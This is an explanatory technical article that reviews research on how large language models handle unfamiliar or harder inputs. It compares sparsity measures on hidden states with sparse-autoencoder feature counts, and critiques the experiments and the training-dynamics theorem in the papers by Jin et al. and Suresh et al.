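# Out-of-distribution inputs and the sparsity of representations in large language models

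## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what sparsity measures

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, selects one, appends it and repeats. Between input and prediction it produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which hold the information about the text that it uses to make the prediction. Developers train the program on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and training adjusts its internal parameters, often billions of them, until the predictions are good.

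Models make more mistakes on inputs that are hard or that differ from their training text, and researchers have looked for signs of this in the hidden states. Two papers report seemingly opposite results. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that harder inputs give a sparser last hidden state, in which a few numbers account for more of the total size. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found that unfamiliar inputs activate more internal features, which are patterns that a separate small network has learned to detect. Whether the two results conflict depends on what each group meant by "unfamiliar" and "sparse".

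### From text to next-token scores

The program works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that Suresh and colleagues studied, every vector has 4,096 numbers, called coordinates.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is a token's vector on entering layer $\ell$, the layer computes

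$$m = h^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{(\ell)}), \qquad h^{(\ell+1)} = m + \mathrm{MLP}(m).$$

This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

The last hidden state is the vector that the final layer outputs at the last input token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the sum of the products of matching coordinates in its row and the hidden state. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives each token's probability.

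Suppose the last hidden state is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying each row by the hidden state gives scores of 2, 1 and −2, which correspond to probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 percent. Most current models also normalise the hidden state just before this multiplication, a step this example omits.

### When an input is out of distribution

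In classical machine learning, distribution shift means that test examples come from a different probability distribution than training examples. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) separates covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from label shift, a change in the mix of correct answers. A spam filter faces covariate shift when senders adopt a new style, and label shift when the share of spam in the mail doubles. The link between inputs and answers can also change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

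An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from outside the training distribution. An engineer can check this for a spam filter with ten thousand stored training messages, but usually not for a large language model, because many developers do not publish their training text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) noted that researchers who test a model on supposedly new words therefore cannot establish that the model never saw them. More models have since been released with their training data, but access alone would not settle whether an input is new. Almost any long prompt is new word for word, and almost any prompt shares most of its phrases with something on the web, so researchers need a scale for how new a prompt is, and they have not agreed on one.

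A language model also has more than one training distribution, because developers train it in stages. They first pretrain it on general text, then fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses, and often then train it on people's preferences between answers. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines OOD separately for each stage. A coding request in an odd format may resemble much of the pretraining text but nothing in the instruction data. If the model fails on such a request, it has failed to follow an instruction, and more knowledge about code would not have helped.

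Researchers have put at least four different things under the one heading, and it pays to keep them apart.

A typo changes the surface form of a text but not its meaning. Suresh and colleagues used typos for their cleanest test. They trained a small model on TinyStories, a corpus of simple GPT-4-generated stories that they expected to contain no typos. Then they misspelled a chosen share of the words in new stories, making one typo per word and keeping each word's length the same. With ordinary tokens, a typo also changes how a word splits into pieces, so their model used single characters as tokens to avoid mixing the two changes.

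An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines known parts in a new way. A model's training data may contain "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" many times, but never a question that joins the two facts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classifies this as compositional generalisation, separate from transfer to new subject areas and from robustness.

A text can also use ordinary words and grammar and be unusual only in making a claim that contradicts what the model has learned. In one passage from the data that Jin and colleagues used, an equation shows that nine expressions are equal, while the true version has only two.

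Difficulty is distinct from unfamiliarity. A model may fail to solve a competition problem that appears on hundreds of web pages, yet easily copy a string of random characters it has never seen. Jin and colleagues use the word "shift" in their paper's title, but they say they are studying difficulty. They don't settle on one definition of it, because pretraining data are opaque and "harder" can mean many things. Instead, they vary the depth of reasoning, the number of answer options, whether knowledge is contradicted, and the length of the context. Adding ten wrong options makes a question harder without making it obviously less familiar.

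Difficulty is how likely a model is to fail on an input, whatever the reason. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives and those in its training data. Shift often raises difficulty, but neither implies the other.

### Accuracy when the training data are fully known

Isolating the effect of distribution shift requires controlling all of the training data, and therefore training a model from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using an artificial environment named DataAlchemy in which texts are strings of letters and tasks are built from two operations. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main tests, a task applied two operations in a row, and the models learned to write out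 the intermediate string before the answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought.

The models' full output was always correct on pairs of operations seen in training. Two operations make four ordered pairs. When the models trained on three of these and were tested on the fourth, their full output was correct in 0.01 percent of cases. When the test pair included an operation absent from training, it was never correct. The outputs were still partly correct. On an edit-distance scale where 0 is an exact match, they scored 0.13 for the new combination and 0.30 for the unseen operation.

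On the held-out pair of operations, the models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time and then got the answer wrong. One such pair was two rotations in a row. Rotating by 13 letters twice shifts each letter by 26 places, so the correct answer is the original string. The models almost never produced it, even though it was in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model finishes the way the most similar training pair finished. In another test, the models were trained on one order of two operations and tested on the other. They always got the intermediate string wrong but still gave the right answer, because the order doesn't change the result.

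Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to the familiar length. Stray symbols in the prompt reduced accuracy, and inserted symbols reduced it most. The pattern held for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. However, models quickly learned an unseen transformation in further training, even when new examples made up only about 0.015 percent of the data.

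Zhao and colleagues back the experiments with an inequality. If no single error can cost more than $B$, then with high probability

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + 2B\,\Delta + \text{a sampling term},$$

where $\Delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of inputs. The bound is true but does little work here. A pair of operations that never occurs in training has probability 0 under one distribution and 1 under the other, so $\Delta = 1$, and the right-hand side exceeds the worst possible error. It neither predicts failure nor rules it out. The same distance also equals 1 when every test input contains a single typo that training never contained, so it cannot separate a slight novelty from a drastic one.

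Later experiments show that changing the training data can remove the zeros. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, also trained a model from scratch, on an invented world of 200 entities with 20 facts each. Training included every fact on its own, but only 95 percent of the facts appeared in two-step questions of the "when was Barack's wife born" kind. The model had to answer without writing out any steps. On two-step questions built from the other 5 percent, accuracy stayed near zero. The researchers then added a second copy of each fact with a placeholder token in front, which moved the fact to the position it would have in the second half of a two-step question. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose to 100 percent without any new two-step questions. Reformatting only the held-out facts did not work; the other facts needed the same format, presumably because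 they tie it to the questions the model had practised. In a larger and sparser invented world, the improvement came later and was still incomplete when training stopped.

Test examples can also require more reasoning steps than the training examples. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained on examples that needed at most four steps solved test examples that needed up to eleven.

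*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to DataAlchemy, using five operations on strings drawn from a six-symbol alphabet. After training on three-step tasks with the steps written out, the model solved 79 percent of nine-step tasks, compared with 5 percent without written steps. When Liang and colleagues taught one operation only in isolation, leaving it out of all multi-step training examples, accuracy on nine-step tasks ranged from 67 to 87 percent, depending on the operation. These results are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Liang and colleagues started from a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, and nobody outside its developer knows how many string puzzles its pretraining text contained. Their training tasks were also far more varied. A model trained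 on only three pairs of operations can succeed by learning three separate routines, so its training does little to favor a general one.

Their analysis explains how a task can be new and still solvable. They prove that the error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its single steps, and that the constant does not grow with the number of steps. If every written step contains all that the next step needs, the model only faces familiar kinds of steps, even though the full task never occurred in training. When they removed the running record of remaining operations from the written steps, accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85 to 68 percent. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar therefore depends partly on whether we consider the whole problem or only the next step.

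### Sparse coordinates

A representation is sparse when most of its values are zero or close to zero. Researchers apply the term to at least three sets of values in language models: the coordinates of a hidden state, the activations of neurons inside an MLP, and the activations of features in a sparse autoencoder.

Jin and colleagues use it for coordinates. Hidden states hardly ever contain exact zeros, so these researchers measure coordinate concentration, how far a few coordinates carry most of a vector's squared size. Write $h_1, \dots, h_d$ for the $d$ coordinates of a vector $h$. Their main measure is Top-k Energy, the share of the squared size that sits in the largest $k$ percent of coordinates:

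$$S_{\text{Top-}k}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^d h_i^2}.$$

Hoyer sparsity compares two ways of measuring length. One is the sum of absolute values, $\|h\|_1$, and the other is the ordinary length $\|h\|_2$, the square root of the sum of squares:

$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|h\|_1 / \|h\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

It is 0 when all coordinates have equal size and 1 when only one differs from zero. Effective rank starts from the shares $p_i = h_i^2 / \sum_j h_j^2$, treats them as probabilities and takes their entropy, a standard measure of evenness:

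$$\mathrm{EffRank}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^d p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Sparsity usually describes matrices, but here it describes a single vector by the fraction of its coordinates in effective use. The simplest measure is the mean absolute value, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i |h_i|$.

The even vector (5, 5, 5, 5) and the peaked vector (9, 3, 3, 1) both have length 10, since the squares of their coordinates add up to 100. The largest 25 percent of four coordinates is one coordinate, which accounts for 25/100 = 0.25 of the squared length in the even vector and 81/100 = 0.81 in the peaked one.

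For Hoyer sparsity, $\sqrt{d}$ is 2 and the denominator is 1. The absolute values add up to 20 for the even vector and 16 for the peaked one, so their sparsities are 2 − 20/10 = 0 and 2 − 16/10 = 0.4.

In the even vector, each of the four shares used to compute effective rank is 0.25. Their entropy is ln 4, its exponential is 4, and the effective rank is 4/4 = 1. In the peaked vector, the shares are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Their entropy is about 0.65, its exponential about 1.92, and the effective rank about 0.48. The mean absolute value is 20/4 = 5 for the even vector and 16/4 = 4 for the peaked one.

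| Measure | (5, 5, 5, 5) | (9, 3, 3, 1) | (18, 6, 6, 2) | Sparser when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-25% Energy | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.81 | higher |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | higher |
| Effective rank | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | lower |
| Mean absolute value | 5 | 4 | 8 | lower |

All four measures rank the peaked vector as sparser. The third column of numbers shows the peaked vector doubled. Doubling multiplies every square by four in both the numerator and the denominator, so Top-k Energy and effective rank don't change, and in Hoyer sparsity the factor of two cancels. But the mean absolute value rises from 4 to 8, above the even vector's 5, so it would now rank the peaked vector as denser. Jin and colleagues recognise this dependence on scale and compare mean absolute values only within one model, layer and token position, where vector lengths are broadly similar. Even there, a lower value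 may mean a shorter vector instead of a more concentrated one.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates and are never perfectly even, so a more useful baseline is a long vector of random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Its largest 5 percent of coordinates account for about 28 percent of its squared size, its Hoyer sparsity is about 0.2, and its effective rank is about 0.48. A hidden state with a Top-5% Energy of 0.3 is therefore barely more concentrated than this baseline.

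### Sparse neurons and sparse features

Inside each MLP, the vector expands into a longer list of intermediate values, one for each neuron, before it shrinks back to its usual length. A neuron fires on a token when its value is clearly above zero. Only a small fraction of neurons fire on any given token. Jin and colleagues review earlier work on this "lazy neuron" phenomenon and note that it is more pronounced in larger models. Engineers care about it because a program can save computation by skipping the neurons that don't fire. But these values lie inside a layer, and the MLP mixes them together before it adds anything to the residual stream, so the last hidden state can have many large coordinates even when few neurons fire.

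The remaining sense concerns features, and requires a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few entries of a large dictionary, where each entry is a direction, a vector of length one. Researchers use it because a single coordinate of a hidden state often has no clear meaning, while a dictionary direction often matches a recognisable concept. In the version that Suresh and colleagues use, a hidden state $x$ from the residual stream goes through two steps:

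$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz.$$

The matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ give every feature a raw value, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. What remains in $z$ is the strength of each active feature. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, and their weighted sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

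The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. The directions must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser, by shrinking $z$ and scaling up $D$ to match.

The dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has coordinates. For the small TinyStories model, it has 4,096 features for 512 coordinates. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used an existing autoencoder from the interpretability company Goodfire. It has 65,536 features for 4,096 coordinates and was trained on hidden states from layer 19, a middle-to-late layer.

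The feature count is the number of entries of $z$ above zero. For one token, it is called $L_0$; for a whole input, it can be the number of distinct features active on at least one token. Some autoencoders fix the number of active features in advance. Suresh and colleagues avoided those because a count fixed by design cannot vary with the input. The count also depends on scale. Doubling $x$ leaves the offsets $b$ unchanged, so it can raise a feature from just below zero to above it.

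The two example vectors show that a vector with sparser coordinates can have a higher feature count, depending on the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has five directions: the four coordinate axes and the diagonal (½, ½, ½, ½). The even vector (5, 5, 5, 5) is 10 times the diagonal, so one active feature rebuilds it with a total strength of 10, compared with 20 using the four axes. The peaked vector (9, 3, 3, 1) has sparser coordinates, but its exact code with the smallest total strength uses four active features: 2 of the diagonal, 8 of the first axis, and 2 each of the second and third. If we add a sixth direction, (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), the peaked vector also needs only one feature, while its coordinates and all four measures in the table stay the same.

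## Whether training explains the sparser states

On several benchmarks and model families, Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs produce a more concentrated last hidden state. They attribute this pattern to training. They argue that early training concentrates the hidden state in a few coordinates and that later training spreads it out again only for inputs the model has mastered, so the state for an unfamiliar input stays concentrated. They support this account with an experiment on models trained from scratch and a theorem about a simplified training process.

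### An invented world of facts and rules

To know exactly what a model has seen, Jin and colleagues trained their own models on a synthetic knowledge graph, a network of invented entities joined by invented relations. Each fact has the form "Q12 P5 Q40", meaning that entity 12 stands in relation 5 to entity 40. Rules produce new facts from old ones:

$$r_3(x,z) \Leftarrow r_1(x,y) \land r_2(y,z).$$

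If $x$ has relation $r_1$ to $y$, and $y$ has relation $r_2$ to $z$, then $x$ has relation $r_3$ to $z$. For example, a parent's brother is an uncle.

A program first draws the rules, ensuring that no relation ends up defining itself, and creates a new chain of entities for each rule. It then adds entities one at a time and links them to existing ones, using relations that tend to occur together in the rules. At intervals it applies some of the rules to the graph and adds the facts that follow. The training text mixes facts that follow from rules with facts that don't, and the program deletes every fact it did not select for training. The models read each fact one character at a time and learn to predict the next. In a test, a model receives the first entity and the relation and must supply the second entity.

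The easy test set contains facts from the training text, so it measures memory. The medium and hard sets contain facts that follow from the rules but never occurred in training. Facts in the medium set need a rule of at least three steps, while those in the hard set need only one or two.

Jin and colleagues explain that short rules make harder questions because they are easy to satisfy, so one question often has several valid answers. "Who is Anna's uncle?" has four if Anna has four uncles. A long chain of conditions often leaves only one answer. The hard set's difficulty therefore comes from ambiguity. Its facts are no less familiar than the medium set's, since training contained neither. The generator also has an optional setting that draws short rules more often, which would make the hard set's rules more familiar than the medium set's.

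### Results for four model sizes

The models follow the Llama architecture and range from 20 million to 1.34 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy and Top-5% Energy, which is higher for sparser states. All columns except the first two are percentages.

| Parameters | Training steps | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Top-5% Energy, easy | Top-5% Energy, medium | Top-5% Energy, hard |
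|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 billion | 2,500 | 64 | 42 | 31 | 26.11 | 26.03 | 26.26 |
| 0.04 billion | 2,000 | 71 | 50 | 24 | 25.96 | 25.94 | 26.06 |
| 0.17 billion | 2,000 | 85 | 56 | 44 | 27.70 | 27.70 | 27.78 |
| 0.17 billion | 2,500 | 81 | 58 | 37 | 27.64 | 27.58 | 27.76 |
| 1.34 billion | 1,500 | 78 | 57 | 37 | 30.28 | 30.54 | 30.84 |
| 1.34 billion | 2,000 | 83 | 63 | 34 | 30.00 | 30.23 | 30.55 |
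| 1.34 billion | 2,500 | 81 | 63 | 38 | 29.60 | 29.75 | 30.11 |

Only the largest model shows the full order, with the easy set densest and the hard set sparsest. The order holds at all three checkpoints on both Top-10% Energy and effective rank. In the smaller models, the medium set is at least as dense as the easy one. The hard set is the sparsest in every row, but in the smaller models it differs from the easy set by only 0.08 to 0.15 points.

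Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is learned, since nothing in the training objective rewards sparsity, and that it appears once a model is large enough and has trained for long enough. They suggest that the smaller models may lack the capacity for such complex data. The table is only partly consistent with this. The 0.17-billion-parameter model scored 81, 58 and 37 percent on the three sets after 2,500 steps, and the 1.34-billion-parameter model scored 78, 57 and 37 percent after 1,500 steps. Only the larger model shows the pattern, although the two were about equally accurate, so size seems to matter in some way that accuracy doesn't capture.

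The differences are also small. At 2,500 steps, the hard set exceeds the easy set by 0.51 points in the largest model. In Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary pretrained model, passages that contradict the model's knowledge raised the same measure by about 6 points. The table gives no error ranges. Its accuracies are all whole percentages, as they would be if each set had 100 questions. With sets that small, a difference of a tenth of a point could easily be noise.

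Most of the 0.51-point difference between easy and hard lies between the two unseen sets, medium and hard. The gap between easy and medium, where facts go from seen to unseen, is 0.15 points, and the gap between medium and hard, where answers go from mostly unique to ambiguous, is 0.36. At 1,500 steps these gaps were 0.26 and 0.30, so the first shrank with further training while the second grew. If familiarity were the cause, the first gap should have widened. The results fit better with a rival explanation, that concentration reflects the model's uncertainty about the next token.

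Both comparisons are confounded, because seen facts can also be ambiguous. A better design would divide both seen and unseen facts into those with one valid answer and those with several. The same generator could produce all four groups.

### The rise and fall during training

Jin and colleagues also tracked the largest model over a 5,000-step run, measuring the average concentration on a fixed set of training examples every 200 steps. Top-5% Energy rose from about 0.275 to a peak of about 0.318 near step 1,300, then fell to about 0.278 by the end. Accuracy rose from near 10 percent to above 60 percent by the peak, then settled between 75 and 80 percent.

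They call the rise "feature selection", in which the model amplifies the directions that matter for the task and suppresses the rest. They call the fall "feature consolidation", in which it spreads what it has learned over more coordinates. These names are interpretations, because the curve shows only how concentrated the states were, not which information moved where.

Concentration swings by about 4 points over training, roughly eight times the gap between the easy and hard sets, so the effect of training is large enough to produce that gap. But for familiarity to explain the gap, concentration must also fall later in training for mastered inputs and fall less, or not at all, for unfamiliar ones. Instead, the states for unseen facts spread out at least as fast as those for memorised ones. Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, Top-5% Energy fell by 0.68 points on the easy set, 0.79 on the medium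 set and 0.73 on the hard set.

The timing is a second difficulty for Jin and colleagues' idea that more exposure leads to a better-learned pattern, which in turn leads to lower sparsity. For the first 1,300 steps, sparsity rose as exposure increased and learning improved, and most of the gain in accuracy came while the states were becoming more concentrated.

A low Top-5% Energy can't by itself be a sign of mastery, because the untrained model had one too. Its value was 0.275, slightly lower than the finished model's 0.278. Both are close to 0.28, the value for a vector of random draws from a normal distribution.

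The 0.17-billion-parameter model went through a similar rise and fall, but it does not show the full ordering across the test sets. The two-phase curve alone is therefore not enough to explain that ordering.

The learning rate schedule may also explain the shape of the curve. The reported training setup raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over the first fifth of the run and then lowers it gradually. In a 5,000-step run, the rate starts to fall at step 1,000, shortly before concentration peaks. A run with a constant learning rate would show whether the rise and fall in concentration depend on the schedule.

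### How representations change in other training runs

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked hidden states over much longer training runs in OLMo2 and Pythia, two families of open models. After a short warmup, the hidden states expanded into more directions during an "entropy-seeking" phase, then gathered along a few main directions during a "compression-seeking" phase. This sequence appeared in models of different sizes, even though the training loss fell almost steadily. OLMo2 7B also showed signs of further phases late in its training.

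The two groups measured different things, so this only seems to reverse the order that Jin and colleagues report, with spreading first and concentration second. Researchers doing this kind of work measure how many directions the hidden states of many inputs occupy together, often using the effective rank of the covariance matrix, or covariance rank for short.

The two measures can change independently. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are each as concentrated as possible, yet together they occupy all four directions. Multiples of (5, 5, 5, 5) all lie along one direction, although each is spread perfectly evenly. The phases in OLMo2 and Pythia therefore neither confirm nor contradict the two-phase curve, but they do suggest that 5,000 steps on invented facts may show only the early part of a longer process.

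*Logic Before Language* (2026) found a pattern consistent with the same expansion and compression in new training runs, although the timing and size of the change varied between layers. In the middle and later stages of language training, models that had first trained on formal derivations had a much lower covariance rank than a model that had skipped this logic stage. The paper also credits the logic stage with helping the models acquire skills, so compact representations aren't necessarily a sign of poor learning.

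The best outside support for a link with familiarity comes from *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), which took a model already trained on language and trained it on time series (sequences of measurements over time). As the model learned time series, it became worse at predicting text, and the covariance rank of its states for text fell from about 165 to about 25. But the rank of its states for time series also fell moderately, and covariance rank fell in every layer of another model trained on time series from random parameters, so both learning and forgetting can reduce rank.

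### The theorem step by step

The theorem of Jin and colleagues describes how the hidden states of $n$ training examples move during training. Here $h_i$ stands for the whole hidden state of example $i$, with $d$ coordinates. Its rate of change is

$$\dot h_i = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} K_{ik}\, g_k \;-\; \lambda_h h_i \;+\; r_i .$$

The first term represents learning. In the vector $g_k = W^\top(p_k - e_{y_k})$, the error on example $k$ is the model's probabilities $p_k$ minus $e_{y_k}$, which has a one at the correct answer and zeros elsewhere. The unembedding matrix $W$ maps this error back into hidden-state coordinates. The number $K_{ik}$ sets how strongly learning from example $k$ moves the state of example $i$. The second term pulls every state towards zero. It stands in for weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update. The remainder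 $r_i$ is whatever the simplification leaves out.

The theorem follows the mean absolute value of all coordinates over all training examples:

$$N = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h_i\|_1 .$$

The proof smooths the absolute value slightly near zero, a correction that the formulas below omit.

In the first phase, decay wins. It removes an amount proportional to $N$, while learning and the remainder together can add at most some fixed amount $B_0$. Therefore

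$$\dot N \le B_0 - \lambda_h N,$$

and $N$ must fall whenever it is above $B_0/\lambda_h$.

The second phase needs a group of training examples that the model still gets wrong. On each of them, the wrong answers must keep at least a certain probability, and one wrong answer must stand out from the others. The direction that favours the right answer over this wrong one must broadly match the signs of the state's coordinates, so that correcting the error pushes the coordinates further from zero. The examples must interfere little with one another, and the model must have nearly finished learning all the other training examples.

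Under these conditions learning adds at least some amount $\mu$ per unit of time. With $r_0$ as a limit on the remainder,

$$\dot N \ge \mu - r_0 - \lambda_h N = \lambda_h (N_* - N), \qquad N_* = \frac{\mu - r_0}{\lambda_h}.$$

If $N$ starts far enough below $N_*$, it rises for the whole of a fixed window of time.

This result gives two separate guarantees, and Jin and colleagues say that it does not establish a full fall and rise over one continuous stretch of training. The first guarantee does not ensure a steady decrease beyond its time limit. The second applies only if its conditions hold at some later time, and nobody knows in advance whether they will.

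### What the theorem leaves unexplained

Unlike $N$, Top-k Energy does not depend on scale. Decay alone shrinks every coordinate of a state by the same factor, which lowers $N$ but leaves Top-k Energy unchanged. Decay drives the first phase, but it therefore cannot account for the observed rise in Top-k Energy.

The mismatch between the theorem and the experiment arose when the paper was revised. An earlier version ranked examples by their summed absolute values (the $\ell_1$ norm), the measure the theorem still uses. The latest version instead uses Top-k Energy, which ignores scale. Its appendix still mentions an "$\ell_1$ trend shown in the main text", although the curve there now shows Top-k Energy.

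The theorem conflicts more directly with the experiments over weight decay. Its first phase requires $\lambda_h$ to be above zero, and the threshold $B_0/\lambda_h$ grows without limit as $\lambda_h$ approaches zero. Yet the appendix reports that the models were trained without weight decay. Their states still became more concentrated, so something outside the theorem must have caused it. The growth argument is less affected, because the same conditions still make $N$ rise at a rate of at least $\mu - r_0$ without decay.

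But that growth does not fit the familiarity account, in which mastered inputs become dense. In the theorem, persistent errors push the states of hard examples outwards, while the small errors on mastered examples push their states only a little. If a larger $N$ meant a denser state, the theorem would imply denser states for the hardest training examples.

The conditions are also very demanding. The guaranteed push from the hard examples shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the proof's allowance for interference from mastered examples does not. Together, the stated bounds require the model to give wrong answers a total probability below $1/n^2$ on every mastered example, which is less than one in a million with 1,000 training examples. Each guaranteed window of growth must also be shorter than $1/(n\lambda_h)$. With the same 1,000 examples, that is a thousandth of the time decay alone would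 need to shrink a state by about 63 percent. A sharper proof might relax these limits.

The theorem's sums run only over training examples, so it does not cover unseen inputs. One can extend the equation to a new input by including how strongly each training example moves that input's state. If the input resembles nothing in the training data, these influences are close to zero and only decay remains. The state then gets shorter, but its Top-k Energy stays the same. The claim that unfamiliar inputs stay concentrated because they do not undergo the later spreading is a conjecture, which the theorem does not prove.

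### Adaptation or by-product

The first version of the paper made the bolder claim that the sparser states are an adaptive mechanism in the final layers, "a selective filter to stabilize reasoning under uncertainty". On that reading, the model concentrates its state because this helps it handle a hard input. The latest version, from September 2026, drops this claim from its conclusion and describes sparsity as a robust pattern tied to learning, and density as a result of familiarity. Traces of the older idea remain in the appendix, where Jin and colleagues mention an "active suppression" mechanism and suggest that training models to have sparser states might make them more robust.

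The retreat was justified, because sparser states would go with lower benchmark accuracy whether concentration helped with hard problems, harmed the model, or did nothing. Similarly, people with a fever take more medicine than healthy people, but we can't tell from this whether the medicine works.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that coordinate concentration in the last hidden state could help by itself. In the earlier example, the state (2, 1) and token rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) give scores of 2, 1 and −2. Rotating the state and all three rows by the same angle can change the state to about (2.24, 0) and the rows to about (0.89, −0.45), (0.45, 0.89) and (−0.89, 0.45). The scores are still 2, 1 and −2, so the prediction is identical even though the state has gone from fairly even to completely concentrated.

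The same trick works in a full model if the rotation comes after the final normalisation. A random rotation would give almost any state a Top-5% Energy of about 0.28, whether the input was easy or hard, without changing any answers. So any adaptive benefit would have to come from the computation that produces the state. This also complicates the proposal to train for sparsity, because a model could meet that objective by rotating its final states without becoming more robust.

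Testing the adaptive claim therefore requires intervening in the final layers. Researchers could identify the components that these layers suppress on hard inputs but not on easy ones, restore them while the model processes a hard input, and compare the loss of accuracy with that from random edits of the same size. If the suppression filters out harmful signals, restoring the components should reduce accuracy more than the random edits do, and more on hard inputs than on easy ones. If the suppression is a by-product, restoring them should do no more damage than the random edits. Neither version of the paper reports such an experiment.

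## The finding that unfamiliar inputs activate more features

Using sparse autoencoders, Suresh and colleagues found that more dictionary features became active when models were given misspelled text. Related studies report the same for shuffled words, program code and random tokens. These results suggest the opposite of what Jin and colleagues propose, which is that a model facing an unfamiliar input is "less able to recruit the broad distributed feature subspaces" that it uses on familiar ones.

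### Typos in a model trained without any

The cleanest evidence comes from a small version of GPT-2 with 8 layers and 25 million parameters. Suresh and colleagues trained it from scratch on 650 million characters of TinyStories, then trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the same text. Their program makes typos by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing the capitalisation, and it leaves numerals unchanged.

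At each typo rate, they misspelled 50 new stories in 50 random ways and counted the distinct features that became active at least once in each version. At layer 6, the count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 percent more features were active than on the clean stories, and the results varied little between the random versions.

Misspelled stories should be unfamiliar to a model trained on TinyStories, which should contain almost no typos. They might not be unfamiliar to an ordinary pretrained model, because web text is full of typos. Each misspelled story also has a correctly spelled version with the same plot and words. Both versions have the same number of tokens because each token is a single character. The equal length matters because more features are likely to appear at least once in a longer text.

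However, the design does not separate distribution shift from difficulty, because a typo also makes the following characters harder to predict. Training a copy of the model on misspelled stories would help to separate them, since the same typos would be familiar to that copy.

The experiment also does not show what the extra features represent. In a summary for general readers, Suresh and colleagues call them "unnecessary, spurious concepts" because the clean text does not activate them. That is reasonable for the small model, which was trained only on clean text and so could not have learned a feature for misspellings. A model trained on the web could have learned one, and it would be correct for that feature to activate on a misspelled prompt. It is also unclear whether the extra features belong to the model or to the autoencoder, which was also trained only on clean text.

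### Llama 3.1 8B and the loss of accuracy

Suresh and colleagues then ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. They put typos into the questions but left the instructions and worked examples unchanged. As they misspelled more words, the number of active features at layer 19 grew and accuracy fell. They also measured accuracy, but not features, in two OpenAI models whose internals are not public.

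Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, and a model that has memorised a question may depend on its exact wording. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Llama and GPT-4o mini on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU built to exclude questions that models could have memorised.

| Model | Test | Words with a typo | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
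| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 5% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 75% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | MMLU | 5% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-CF | 75% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU-CF | 75% | 65.3% | 59.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost almost 5 points even though most of that reasoning showed signs that the model had detected the typo.

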